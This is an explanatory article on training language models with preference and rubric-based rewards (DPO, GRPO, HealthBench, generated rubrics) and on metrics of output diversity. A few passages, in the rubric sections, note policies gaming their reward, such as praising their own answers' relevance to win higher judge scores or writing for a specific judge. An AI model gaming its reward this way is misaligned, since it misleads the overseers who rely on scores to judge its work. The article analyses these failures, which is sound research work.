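# Rubric and preference-based rewards for language models and their effect on output diversity

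## Background: training on judgements of quality, and measuring diversity

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on judgements of quality. People, or software standing in for them, decide which of its answers are good, and training makes similar answers more probable. The judgements usually take one of two forms. A judge may compare two answers and pick the better one, which gives a preference. Or an expert or another model may write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain, and a grader then checks each answer against it. In both cases, developers convert the judgement into a number, called the reward, and train the model to increase it.

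Researchers worry that the reward may capture only part of what the expert had in mind, so that a model gets better at what is scored and no better, or worse, at the rest. They also worry that training makes a model's outputs too similar to each other. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained on example answers, but produced much less varied text.

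### From base model to assistant

Developers train a base model only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. If a user types a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, because lists of questions are common on web pages. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after this initial training.

The standard recipe dates from 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues) described the three steps OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

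1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, that is, good answers to prompts. The training set held about 13,000 prompts. The model trained on these texts much as a base model trains on web pages, by raising the probability of each next token, so this step is imitation.
2. Reward modelling. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several answers that the models had written. Records of which answer a judge preferred are preference data. From them the researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that takes any prompt and answer and returns a single score.
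3. Reinforcement learning (RL). On a further 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at all, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion, even though the fine-tuning used only a few tens of thousands of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this result is about particular judges, since the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and the researchers themselves.

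The RL literature has its own vocabulary for the last step. The model in training is the policy, which one can think of as a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt. The reference model is a frozen earlier copy, typically the model as it stood after SFT. Developers keep the copy because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what its judges saw, and a policy that strays far enough will find odd texts that score well and read badly. So they often subtract a cost for straying. In the version that Kirk and colleagues used, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

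R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where RM is the reward model's score and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. To compute it, take answers that the policy writes, ask how many times more probable each is under the policy than under the reference model, and average the logarithms. An answer whose probability has doubled contributes log 2, about 0.69. The weight β sets the price. At the value of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues chose, that answer costs about 0.035 points of reward. The whole deduction is the KL penalty. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small one lets the reward dominate.

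Training recipes have grown since then. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk on the history of the field, Lambert (2026) lists three families of methods: SFT, preference tuning, and RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer by running code or comparing a number. Verifiable rewards entered the standard recipe in 2024. By 2025, with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, large-scale RL had become central to the recipe, and in 2026 several developers began training separate specialist models and merging them into one. "After RL" can therefore refer to quite different training in a 2023 paper than in a 2026 paper.

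Programs cannot check a short story or a doctor's advice the way they can check a sum or a piece of code. For such tasks, developers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists known weaknesses of these judges, including a bias toward longer answers and toward answers they generated themselves. It describes the rubric as the natural refinement of a vague instruction to grade. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give a large positive weight to advising an emergency call, a smaller one to asking how long the pain has lasted, and a negative weight to naming a drug dose. In rubric-based RL, the judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. People can read and edit the standard of quality more easily in a rubric than in a reward model.

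### Two training methods: DPO and GRPO

Running a reward model alongside an RL loop is expensive and temperamental. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without both. The best policy under a KL penalty has a known formula, and one can read the formula backwards: any policy, set beside its reference model, implies a reward for each answer. Apart from a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, that implied reward is β times the logarithm of policy probability over reference probability. DPO computes this quantity for the preferred and the rejected answer in each recorded pair and trains the policy to widen the gap between them:

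loss = −log σ( β · [ log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The policy does not have to generate answers during training, because the preference data already contain them. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that no judge has looked at.

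Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from work by Shao and colleagues on mathematical reasoning in 2024, stays with RL but simplifies it. PPO needs an extra network to estimate what score to expect on each prompt, so that it can tell a good result from an easy prompt. GRPO gets its estimate from the policy's other answers:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. Score each one with whatever supplies the reward: a program, a reward model, or a judge with a rubric.
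3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. Make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to its size.

Suppose four answers in a GRPO group score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, and the policy shifts towards the first and last answers. If a judge instead gives all four answers 0.8, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update, although a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The result is the same whether the answers are equally excellent, equally poor, or different in ways that an expert would spot at once but the judge cannot, because GRPO can use only the differences in score within a group.

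The original method can also exaggerate small differences in score, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, the same as if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1. A difference of 0.01, which may well be noise when the scores come from an LLM judge, then affects the policy as much as the difference between failure and success.

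These steps give an answer no credit for differing from the rest of its group. If two identical answers are the best of the four, both get the full advantage.

### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

The diversity of a model's output can mean how much its answers to the same prompt differ, or how much its answers to different prompts differ. Kirk and colleagues measured both, using 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For per-input diversity, they computed the diversity of each set of 16 answers and averaged the results. For across-input diversity, they pooled the first answer to every prompt and computed the diversity of the pool.

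A model can have diversity per input without diversity across inputs, and vice versa. A model that gives one fixed, sensible reply to each question has no diversity per input but plenty across inputs. A model that varies its replies to each prompt, but always draws on the same openings, morals and character names, may seem lively on any one prompt and monotonous to someone who reads it every day. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) makes the same point about chatbots: high diversity on each test item does not guarantee diversity over the whole test set. A single user with a single request is mostly affected by low diversity per input, while a teacher marking thirty essays on thirty topics, all from the same assistant, is affected by low diversity across inputs.

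Diversity can be lexical, meaning variety of wording, or semantic, meaning variety in what the answers say. "Sorry, but I don't agree" and "I think you are wrong about that" share almost no words but say the same thing. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) takes this pair from a test set in which people wrote replies in varied language, with either similar or differing content.

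### The metrics

*Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD)* measure wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The older "distinct" score divides the number of different n-grams in a set of texts by the total number, and it has a flaw that psychologists met decades ago when they measured children's vocabulary: the more a child says, the lower the ratio, because words repeat. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the total with the number of different tokens one would expect from drawing C tokens at random from a vocabulary of size V:

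EAD = N / ( V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] )

where N is the number of different tokens actually present. Across ten dialogue systems, the rank correlation with crowdworkers' ratings of diversity rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, though only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. The correction is rough, because no real text draws every word with equal probability, and on Twitter data Liu and colleagues still saw the score decline with length.

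*Mean pairwise embedding distance* measures how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The metric is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers. Papers often label it SBERT or Sent-BERT, after the family of embedding models.

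*NLI diversity* measures how much a set of answers agree with or contradict one another. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst run an NLI classifier on every ordered pair of answers, score each pair +1 for a contradiction, 0 for neutral and −1 for an entailment, and sum the scores. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses a rescaled version that is 0 when all answers entail one another, 1 when they are neutral on average, and more than 1 when contradictions outweigh entailments.

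The *Vendi score*, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrows an idea from ecology, where the "effective number of species" in a forest takes account of how evenly the animals are spread among them. For n answers, one fills an n × n table with the similarity of every pair (1 on the diagonal), divides it by n, and finds its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These are never negative and always sum to 1, so one can treat them as shares and compute their entropy:

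Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The result ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. The user chooses the similarity measure, and studies of language models commonly use the embedding cosines described above.

*Policy entropy* can be measured without finished answers. At each position the policy assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy −Σ p log p is high when the probability is spread out and zero when one token has all of it. Training already computes these probabilities, so averaging the entropy over positions tracks diversity with little extra computation. However, this average can be a poor guide to the diversity of whole outputs. If a policy chooses its first token with equal probability from two options, and each option leads to a fixed, unrelated 500-token story, its average entropy is log 2 divided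 by 500, or about 0.001. That is almost zero, even though the policy produces two different stories. A policy that always tells the same story in different words can have high entropy. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates diversity in token predictions from diversity in whole outputs for this kind of reason, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

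### A worked example

Suppose there are four answers, two copies of A and two copies of B, and that A and B have nothing in common.

Four answers make six pairs. Two of the pairs (A with A, B with B) have distance 0 and the other four have distance 1, so the mean pairwise distance is 4/6, about 0.67.

For the Vendi score, the similarity table has a 2 × 2 block of ones for the As, another for the Bs, and zeros elsewhere. Dividing the table by 4 gives eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, so the score is exp(log 2) = 2. This is the number of different answers in the set, which would be hard to guess from 0.67.

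When A and B have nothing in common, their NLI diversity depends on whether they are unrelated or contradict each other. With a perfectly confident classifier, the rescaled version is also 0.67 if they are about unrelated matters, and 1.33 if A says yes and B says no.

The gap between the first two metrics grows with the size of the set. The table below gives the same calculation for sixteen answers split into equal groups, where answers in the same group are identical and answers in different groups are unrelated.

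| Different answers among 16 | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16 |

Halving the number of different answers from 8 to 4 lowers the mean distance only from 0.93 to 0.80. Friedman and Dieng raise this as a general objection to average pairwise measures, which lose sensitivity when diversity is high. The mean distance for two distinct answers has also fallen from 0.67 to 0.53 only because the sample is larger, so figures from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

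Real answers to one prompt share a topic, so their cosines seldom come near 0 and their scores are much lower than a reader might expect from the table. For the base version of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, Karouzos and colleagues report an average distance of 0.32 and a Vendi score of about 3.4 out of a possible 16. These numbers also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which flattens or sharpens the policy's probabilities when it writes. Kirk and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, while Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6, and the lower temperature by itself makes answers more alike.

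### What the metrics miss

Stasaski and Hearst found that a diversity metric can track one kind of variety well and another poorly. On replies that a model wrote at different temperatures, the plain distinct score correlated with temperature at 0.89 and the basic NLI metric at 0.58. On replies where people kept the wording varied and only the content differed, the distinct score's correlation dropped to 0.34, while embedding distance and NLI diversity reached about 0.6, close to the human raters' 0.63.

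The same split between measures appears in trained models. Karouzos and colleagues compared the base model and the final reasoning version of Olmo 3 on creative writing prompts. EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which on its own would suggest a large gain in diversity, but embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Semantic metrics have limitations too. Sixteen stories with the same plot but different settings will probably be some distance apart in embedding space, because each setting brings its own vocabulary. A reader will still notice by the third story that the estranged father always comes back in the last paragraph. Using the same name for the heroine in every story is an obvious repetition, but it hardly changes an average over whole texts. NLI classifiers are trained on single sentences, and two stories about different people neither entail nor contradict each other in any useful sense.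 No published score substitutes for reading a few dozen outputs side by side, but most studies have only the scores.

### When variety is worth having

Training sometimes reduces diversity only by removing mistakes. If a model gives sixteen different answers to 17 × 24, at least fifteen are wrong, and training it to answer only 408 is an improvement. Diversity is valuable in stories, since a second story identical to the first is worth nothing to someone who asked for two. Advice is closer to stories than to arithmetic, because people in different circumstances need different suggestions and there is often more than one sound option. On contested moral and political questions, a model that always gives the same view may influence a very large number of people toward it.

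To separate the diversity lost by removing errors from the rest, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on tasks with checkable answers, once over all sixteen outputs and once over only the correct ones. Any drop among the correct outputs cannot come from removing errors. That drop was 83% of the total on a test of following formatting instructions, 57 to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. The mathematics figure is higher than the multiplication example suggests because the explanations also became more alike, even though only the final answers had to match.

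Wrong answers can have some value while a model is still searching for the right one. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers that a model gave to each problem during RL. The count fell below the base model's on problems the model had solved, as one would hope, but also on problems where every attempt so far had failed. The model had learned to give fewer different answers on the solved problems, and this spread to the unsolved ones, where a new wrong answer was at least another try. The claim that variety is mostly error therefore holds for arithmetic that a model can already do, but less well for problems at the edge of its ability.

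Diversity is hardest to measure on contested questions, because people care about more than the amount of variety in the answers. Karouzos and colleagues point out that their metrics measure how widely answers spread but don't identify which perspectives have been lost. A model's answers could stay widely spread while losing a minority position altogether, or score as nearly collapsed and still include the two or three positions that people actually hold.

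## How expert judgement is turned into a reward

An expert who reads two answers can usually tell which is better and often explain why. Developers train reward models on experts' choices and write rubrics from their explanations, and each method loses a different part of the experts' knowledge.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula

OpenAI derived the reward for InstructGPT from comparisons between answers. To make the reward model, developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that returns a single number r, and train it until the answers experts preferred tend to get higher numbers. An expert's ranking of four answers counts as six pairwise comparisons.

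This training needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one dates from 1952, when the statisticians Bradley and Terry published a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, describe it as the standard basis for reward models. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

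P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ) = exp r(A) / ( exp r(A) + exp r(B) )

Here σ is the same logistic function as in DPO. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

averaged over all pairs. A pair that the model gets right by a gap of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss, and a pair that it gets wrong by the same gap adds 2.13, so training works mostly on the mistakes. The DPO loss is the same expression with the policy's implied reward in place of r.

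A recorded choice doesn't include the expert's reason for it. If physicians prefer answers that ask about symptoms, and those answers are also longer, the network can fit the choices just as well by rewarding length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites this tendency to pick up on length, formatting and annotators' quirks as one reason to look beyond preferences.

The fitted scores also lose information about how experts disagree. If 60% of experts prefer A to B, the fitted gap is about 0.41, whether every expert leans slightly towards A or two camps hold firm and opposite views. Sometimes no set of scores can match the majority preferences. Suppose a physician who cares most about safety ranks three answers A, B, C, one who cares most about clarity ranks them B, C, A, and one who cares most about kindness ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer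 B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, although none of the physicians thinks they are equally good.

### Criteria, weights and verdicts

Rubrics put the expert's reasons directly into the reward. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) distinguish fixed principles, which apply to every prompt, from rubrics that apply to a single prompt. Expert rubrics are mostly of the second kind. The LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, then a program adds up the weights of those criteria and divides by the highest possible total, so that scores are comparable between long and short rubrics.

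As a formula, with wⱼ for the weight of criterion j and cⱼ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not:

score = ( Σ wⱼ cⱼ ) / ( sum of the positive weights )

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading toolkit, also limits scores to between 0 and 1. It puts each criterion to the judge in a separate call, to keep the verdict on one from influencing the next.

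For example, suppose a woman writes that her 80-year-old mother, who takes a blood thinner, slipped in the kitchen an hour ago and hit her head. The mother feels fine and refuses to go to hospital. A physician might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that she needs a medical assessment today, because blood thinners make bleeding in the skull more likely | +5 |
| Lists warning signs that call for an ambulance, such as confusion or repeated vomiting | +3 |
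| Asks which blood thinner she takes | +2 |
| Recommends aspirin or ibuprofen for the pain | −4 |

Answer A meets the three positive criteria, recommends no painkiller and scores 10/10. Answer B leaves out the question about the drug and scores 8/10. The physician still prefers B because it takes the mother's refusal seriously and suggests what the daughter could say to change her mind. Answer A gives correct advice but doesn't help the daughter persuade her mother, and the rubric has no criterion for persuasion.

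If A and B are the whole group in GRPO, their mean reward is 0.9, and subtracting it gives advantages of +0.1 and −0.1. The original method also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +1 and −1. In either case, training lowers the probability of the answer that the physician prefers.

### Rubrics as Rewards: a weighted sum or one overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether rubrics make better rewards than a plain rating, and how best to combine the verdicts on individual criteria. They built two training sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, rather than experts, wrote the rubrics from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question, and the models labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

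For the explicit method, the researchers gave the four labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and divided the weighted sum by the total of all the weights. With this phrasing, avoiding the wrong painkillers in the example of the fall would earn 4 points, so A would score 14/14 and B 12/14. A blank response would score 4/14, or 0.29, instead of the zero it gets under the earlier formula.

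For the implicit method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer one overall rating from 1 to 10. The main baseline used the same kind of rating without a rubric. All versions trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The explicit method takes more work because judging 16 answers on an average of 7.5 criteria requires 120 verdicts per prompt.

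The implicit method performed best overall. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over the plain rating of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test with physician-written criteria, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of hard science questions. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics specific to each prompt.

The HealthBench gain should be discounted somewhat, because HealthBench is also scored with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test. The policy may have learned partly to write for checklists and for that particular judge. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but these objections don't apply to it because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key.

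In another experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare physicians' rubrics with generated ones.

| Training signal | Score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers (SFT) | 20.4% |
| Plain 1–10 rating | 23.9% |
| 1–10 rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
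| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two rows differ by only about one point, which is too little to rank them. The drop to 32.0% without reference answers suggests that much of the generated rubrics' value came from the expert answers used to write them. Imitating those answers gave the worst result in the table, so the expert's knowledge was more useful as a source of criteria than as text to copy.

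The weights seemed to matter little. In an ablation, the policy scored 37.2% with the full rubrics, 37.2% without pitfalls and 38.8% without the importance labels. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write weak pitfalls, because predicting how answers will go wrong takes experience in the field.

With the implicit method, the judge gives a single rating, so nobody can see how much each criterion counted, and the reward is almost as opaque as a reward model's score.

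### HealthBench and how far physicians agree

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the main large-scale case of expert-written criteria. It has 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that 262 physicians took part and that the criteria's weights range from −10 to +10. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which reused the rubrics to grade Google's AI search summaries, breaks down the criteria for 3,474 of the conversations. Among these, the median conversation has 12 criteria, about 30% of the criteria describe content to avoid, and some 85% apply to only one conversation.

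The rest are consensus criteria, which form the basis of a separate subset. There are only 34, and they recur across many conversations. They cover common situations such as emergency referrals, hedging and asking for missing context. In a separate consensus process, physicians also agreed on labels for the conversations, such as whether the user had given enough context and whether more information could settle the uncertainty.

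OpenAI then had 186 of the physicians check model answers against the consensus criteria. They gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. Two graders choosing "met" at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of pairs, so the physicians did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. OpenAI's own figures for agreement between physicians range from 55 to 75%, which is lower than the raw rate implies, apparently because the measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight.

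Borgohain and Mariathas found that little of the disagreement between physicians came from some being stricter graders than others. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion another 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% was specific to particular combinations of answer, criterion and grader. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information that the user could have supplied, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain and 13% where medicine has no settled answer. Clearer prompts might therefore reduce disagreement, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

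Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

Criteria written by physicians can also be checked against published clinical guidelines. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, did this for a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional. Guidelines supported 881 of its 985 clinical criteria, contradicted 28 and did not cover the points in another 67. A language model did most of the matching, and the researchers allow for an error rate of up to 3%. Most of these criteria are therefore established medicine, so physicians probably disagree more about whether a given answer meets them than about the criteria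 themselves.

### What the score leaves out

The rubric for the fall makes five simplifications, and each of them also affects real rubrics.

Adding up points treats the criteria as separate, so the total cannot reflect how the importance of one criterion depends on the rest of the answer. The list of warning signs earns 3 points in any answer, but a physician would value it far more in an answer that leaves the mother at home, where it is the only thing protecting her, than in one that sends her to hospital, where it is an extra precaution. Separate criteria can also overlap. In a sample medical rubric from Gunjal and colleagues, an answer earns 5 points for applying a dosing formula and 3 more for showing the same multiplication.

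The weights are fixed in advance and are hard to choose well. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but recommends ibuprofen scores 6/10, while a short, safe answer that only says to get an assessment today scores 5/10. A physician could reverse that order by changing the ibuprofen penalty from −4 to −6, but only after noticing the problem. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, avoids this choice by using exactly 30 unweighted criteria per case, but concedes that equal weights do not capture how serious an error is.

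Weights can also come from an expert's own choices. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a procedure that starts with every possible set of weights and discards those that contradict an evaluator's comparisons. If the evaluator prefers answer B to answer A, no set of positive weights fits, because the two differ only on the third criterion, which A meets. The procedure can detect such conflicts, which show that a weighted sum of the listed criteria does not describe how the evaluator judges. Sometimes a weighted sum does fit. Rao and Callison-Burch inferred weights for four college chemistry questions from teaching assistants' marks, and on three of them a weighted sum explained at least 98.5% of the variation. Chemistry marking may be unusually well suited to this, since graders often award points for each step.

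Yes-or-no verdicts discard partial success. Suppose B told the daughter to take the box of tablets to the hospital. That would serve most of the purpose of asking which drug it is, but the judge could award only 2 points or none. Graded scales keep more of the expert's opinion but are harder to apply. In a test on 100 chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that the judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion and 38 to 58% of the time on four graded ones, though its graded scores were usually within one step of the reference. The test used synthetic conversations and only one yes-or-no criterion, so it is weak evidence about formats in general.

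Unlisted virtues count for nothing. Rezaei and colleagues write the expert's true reward as two sums:

true reward = Σ (listed weights × verdicts) + Σ (unlisted weights × verdicts)

If help with persuading the mother is worth 4 points, B deserves 12 and A deserves 10. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the gap between the actual training update and the correct one is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria the rubric leaves out. Adding good criteria lowers this limit, but nobody can calculate it for a real rubric because the missing weights are unknown. In their example, a chemistry rubric gives 9 points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. One answer adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and another adds a needless fact about solubility, but both get full marks.

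Finally, the rubric hides disagreement. One physician might give the question about the blood thinner 4 points because the treatment depends on the drug, while another might give it 0 because the hospital will look it up anyway. The average is a weight of +2, which neither physician chose. Using a single verdict on each criterion also hides the 22.5% of HealthBench cases where the graders disagreed.

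### Rubrics that models write

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models write the criteria. The simplest method is to show a model the question, preferably with an expert's answer, and ask it to write a rubric. Other methods start from pairs of answers.

In OpenRubrics, a model reads a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and writes criteria that explain the difference. These are "hard rules" for explicit demands in the prompt and "principles" for general qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues discard rubrics that lead to the wrong choice. They use the remaining data to train one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them. Together, the two models averaged 70.1 on a collection of reward-model tests, against 61.7 for the best comparable model of similar size.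 *CDRRM* (2026) describes a similar filter for rubrics.

The filter checks only that a rubric reproduces the recorded choice. If the preferred answer was also the shorter one, a rubric that requires brevity passes, whatever the person's reason for choosing that answer. For their science and medical data, Liu and colleagues used existing reward models instead of people to rank the answers, so those rubrics reflect the reward models' preferences.

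*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further with Rubric-ARM, a system that alternates between training the judge by RL with the rubric writer fixed and training the rubric writer by RL with the judge fixed. Both models are rewarded when the judge's verdict matches the recorded preference, and the judge gets a small extra reward for working through every criterion. The average score on the same tests rose from 70.1 to 74.8. But no step requires an expert to look at the rubric, and the rubric writer learns to produce whatever text helps the judge predict the recorded preference. The expert only chooses between answers, as in the comparison route, and the rubric is an intermediate step in predicting that choice.

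Rezaei and colleagues start with a rubric supplied by a human expert, which averages 18 criteria for a question in science or mathematics, and add to it during training. At each step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric does not yet cover into new criteria with positive weights, usually about eight after it removes duplicates.

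The additions raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers, from 46.4% with the human rubric alone to 55.0%. After correction for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for a good part of the uncorrected gain. The human rubrics did better than generated ones on seven of nine measures. Gunjal and colleagues instead found a near-tie between the two, but their generating model had an expert's answer to work from.

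This method could help in the case of the mother in the kitchen if the policy happened to write both A and B, because o3-mini might then pick out the advice on persuasion and add it to the rubric. But o3-mini determines which differences matter and how much weight they get, so it might equally add a criterion that the physician thinks trivial. Some researchers bring back expert judgement by revising a rubric until it ranks expert writing above a model's. New criteria can also close loopholes that policies have begun to exploit, for example by praising the relevance of their own answers to get a higher score from the judge. *Rubricon* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that researchers seldom test whether generated rubrics still work on answers from later, stronger models.

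### Who does the judging

Even when experts only choose between answers, someone has to decide who counts as an expert. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. For HealthBench it used physicians, whose qualifications are easy to check and who have guidelines to refer to. Fiction and poetry writers aren't licensed, so a company that wants expert judges in those fields has to set its own criteria.

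In 2026 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, advertised for writing specialists to evaluate, edit and write text for training. Its *Writing Specialist* listing gave the pay as $40 to $125 an hour. According to Gizmodo, novelists had to meet at least two conditions from a list that included a contract with a major publisher, sales of more than 50,000 copies and ten or more short stories in outlets such as *The New Yorker*. The application form, under the company's current recruiting name, SpaceXSI, also required applicants to upload proof of each qualification and two writing samples.

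According to the advertisement, poets needed a command of classical forms such as the sonnet and the villanelle. Mint quotes its warning, "If your publication record is primarily free verse, please do not apply." The stated reason was that the work requires a deep understanding of classical forms. That is fair if the aim is to teach a model to write villanelles, and language models do make mistakes in metre and rhyme. But the rule against free verse excludes many published poets, including some who know the classical forms well, because free verse has been common in English for a century.

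Formal verse also suits rubrics. A villanelle has nineteen lines and two refrains, and a judge can check both with a yes or a no. Criteria for line breaks in free verse are much harder to write. A company that builds rewards from checkable criteria therefore has a practical reason to prefer judges whose standards are explicit rules, whether or not that was xAI's reason.

This kind of selection can also make the judges look more reliable than they are, because it leaves out the people most likely to disagree. Poets with similar training will probably agree with each other more often than poets in general, so a reward model would fit their choices more closely and a rubric would produce fewer split verdicts.

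## Comparisons of automated graders with experts

University teachers were arguing about rubrics long before anyone trained a language model with one. Critics complained that a marker who can recognise good work by reading it must instead list some of its features, then give high marks to dull work that has them and lower marks to fine work that lacks them. LLM judges make this complaint easier to test, because researchers can have them score expert and machine writing under different criteria and see which scores higher.

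### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) discusses grading essays, designs, clinical consultations and other tasks with no single correct answer. Such work can be good in very different ways, so Sadler distinguishes the quality of a whole piece from its "qualities", or individual properties.

In analytic grading, the teacher judges an essay on each preset criterion separately and combines the judgments by a rule, commonly a weighted sum, as in most rubric rewards. In holistic grading, the teacher grades the essay as a whole and then explains the grade. The teacher still mentions criteria in the explanation, but can pick different ones for different essays.

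Sadler argues that the two methods would give many pieces different grades even if markers never made a mistake, because preset criteria often miss what is special about a piece. If that is right, better-drafted criteria and more careful marking would not make the grades agree.

Sadler states that the argument has limits. It doesn't cover technical tasks where a good solution simply means a correct, efficient and robust one. Some of it also doesn't apply when the marker combines the verdicts by an overall judgement instead of a formula. Gunjal and colleagues got better results from one overall rating of this kind than from their weighted sum.

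The argument is also hard to confirm, because showing which method comes closer to the true grade requires knowing that grade, and Sadler concedes that assuming one exists begs the question. A defender of analytic grading could reply that the holistic marker is wrong when the two methods differ. In notes for a keynote lecture, Sadler more bluntly calls the theoretical backing for analytic approaches weak and says they often produce unsound judgments.

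### The case for written criteria

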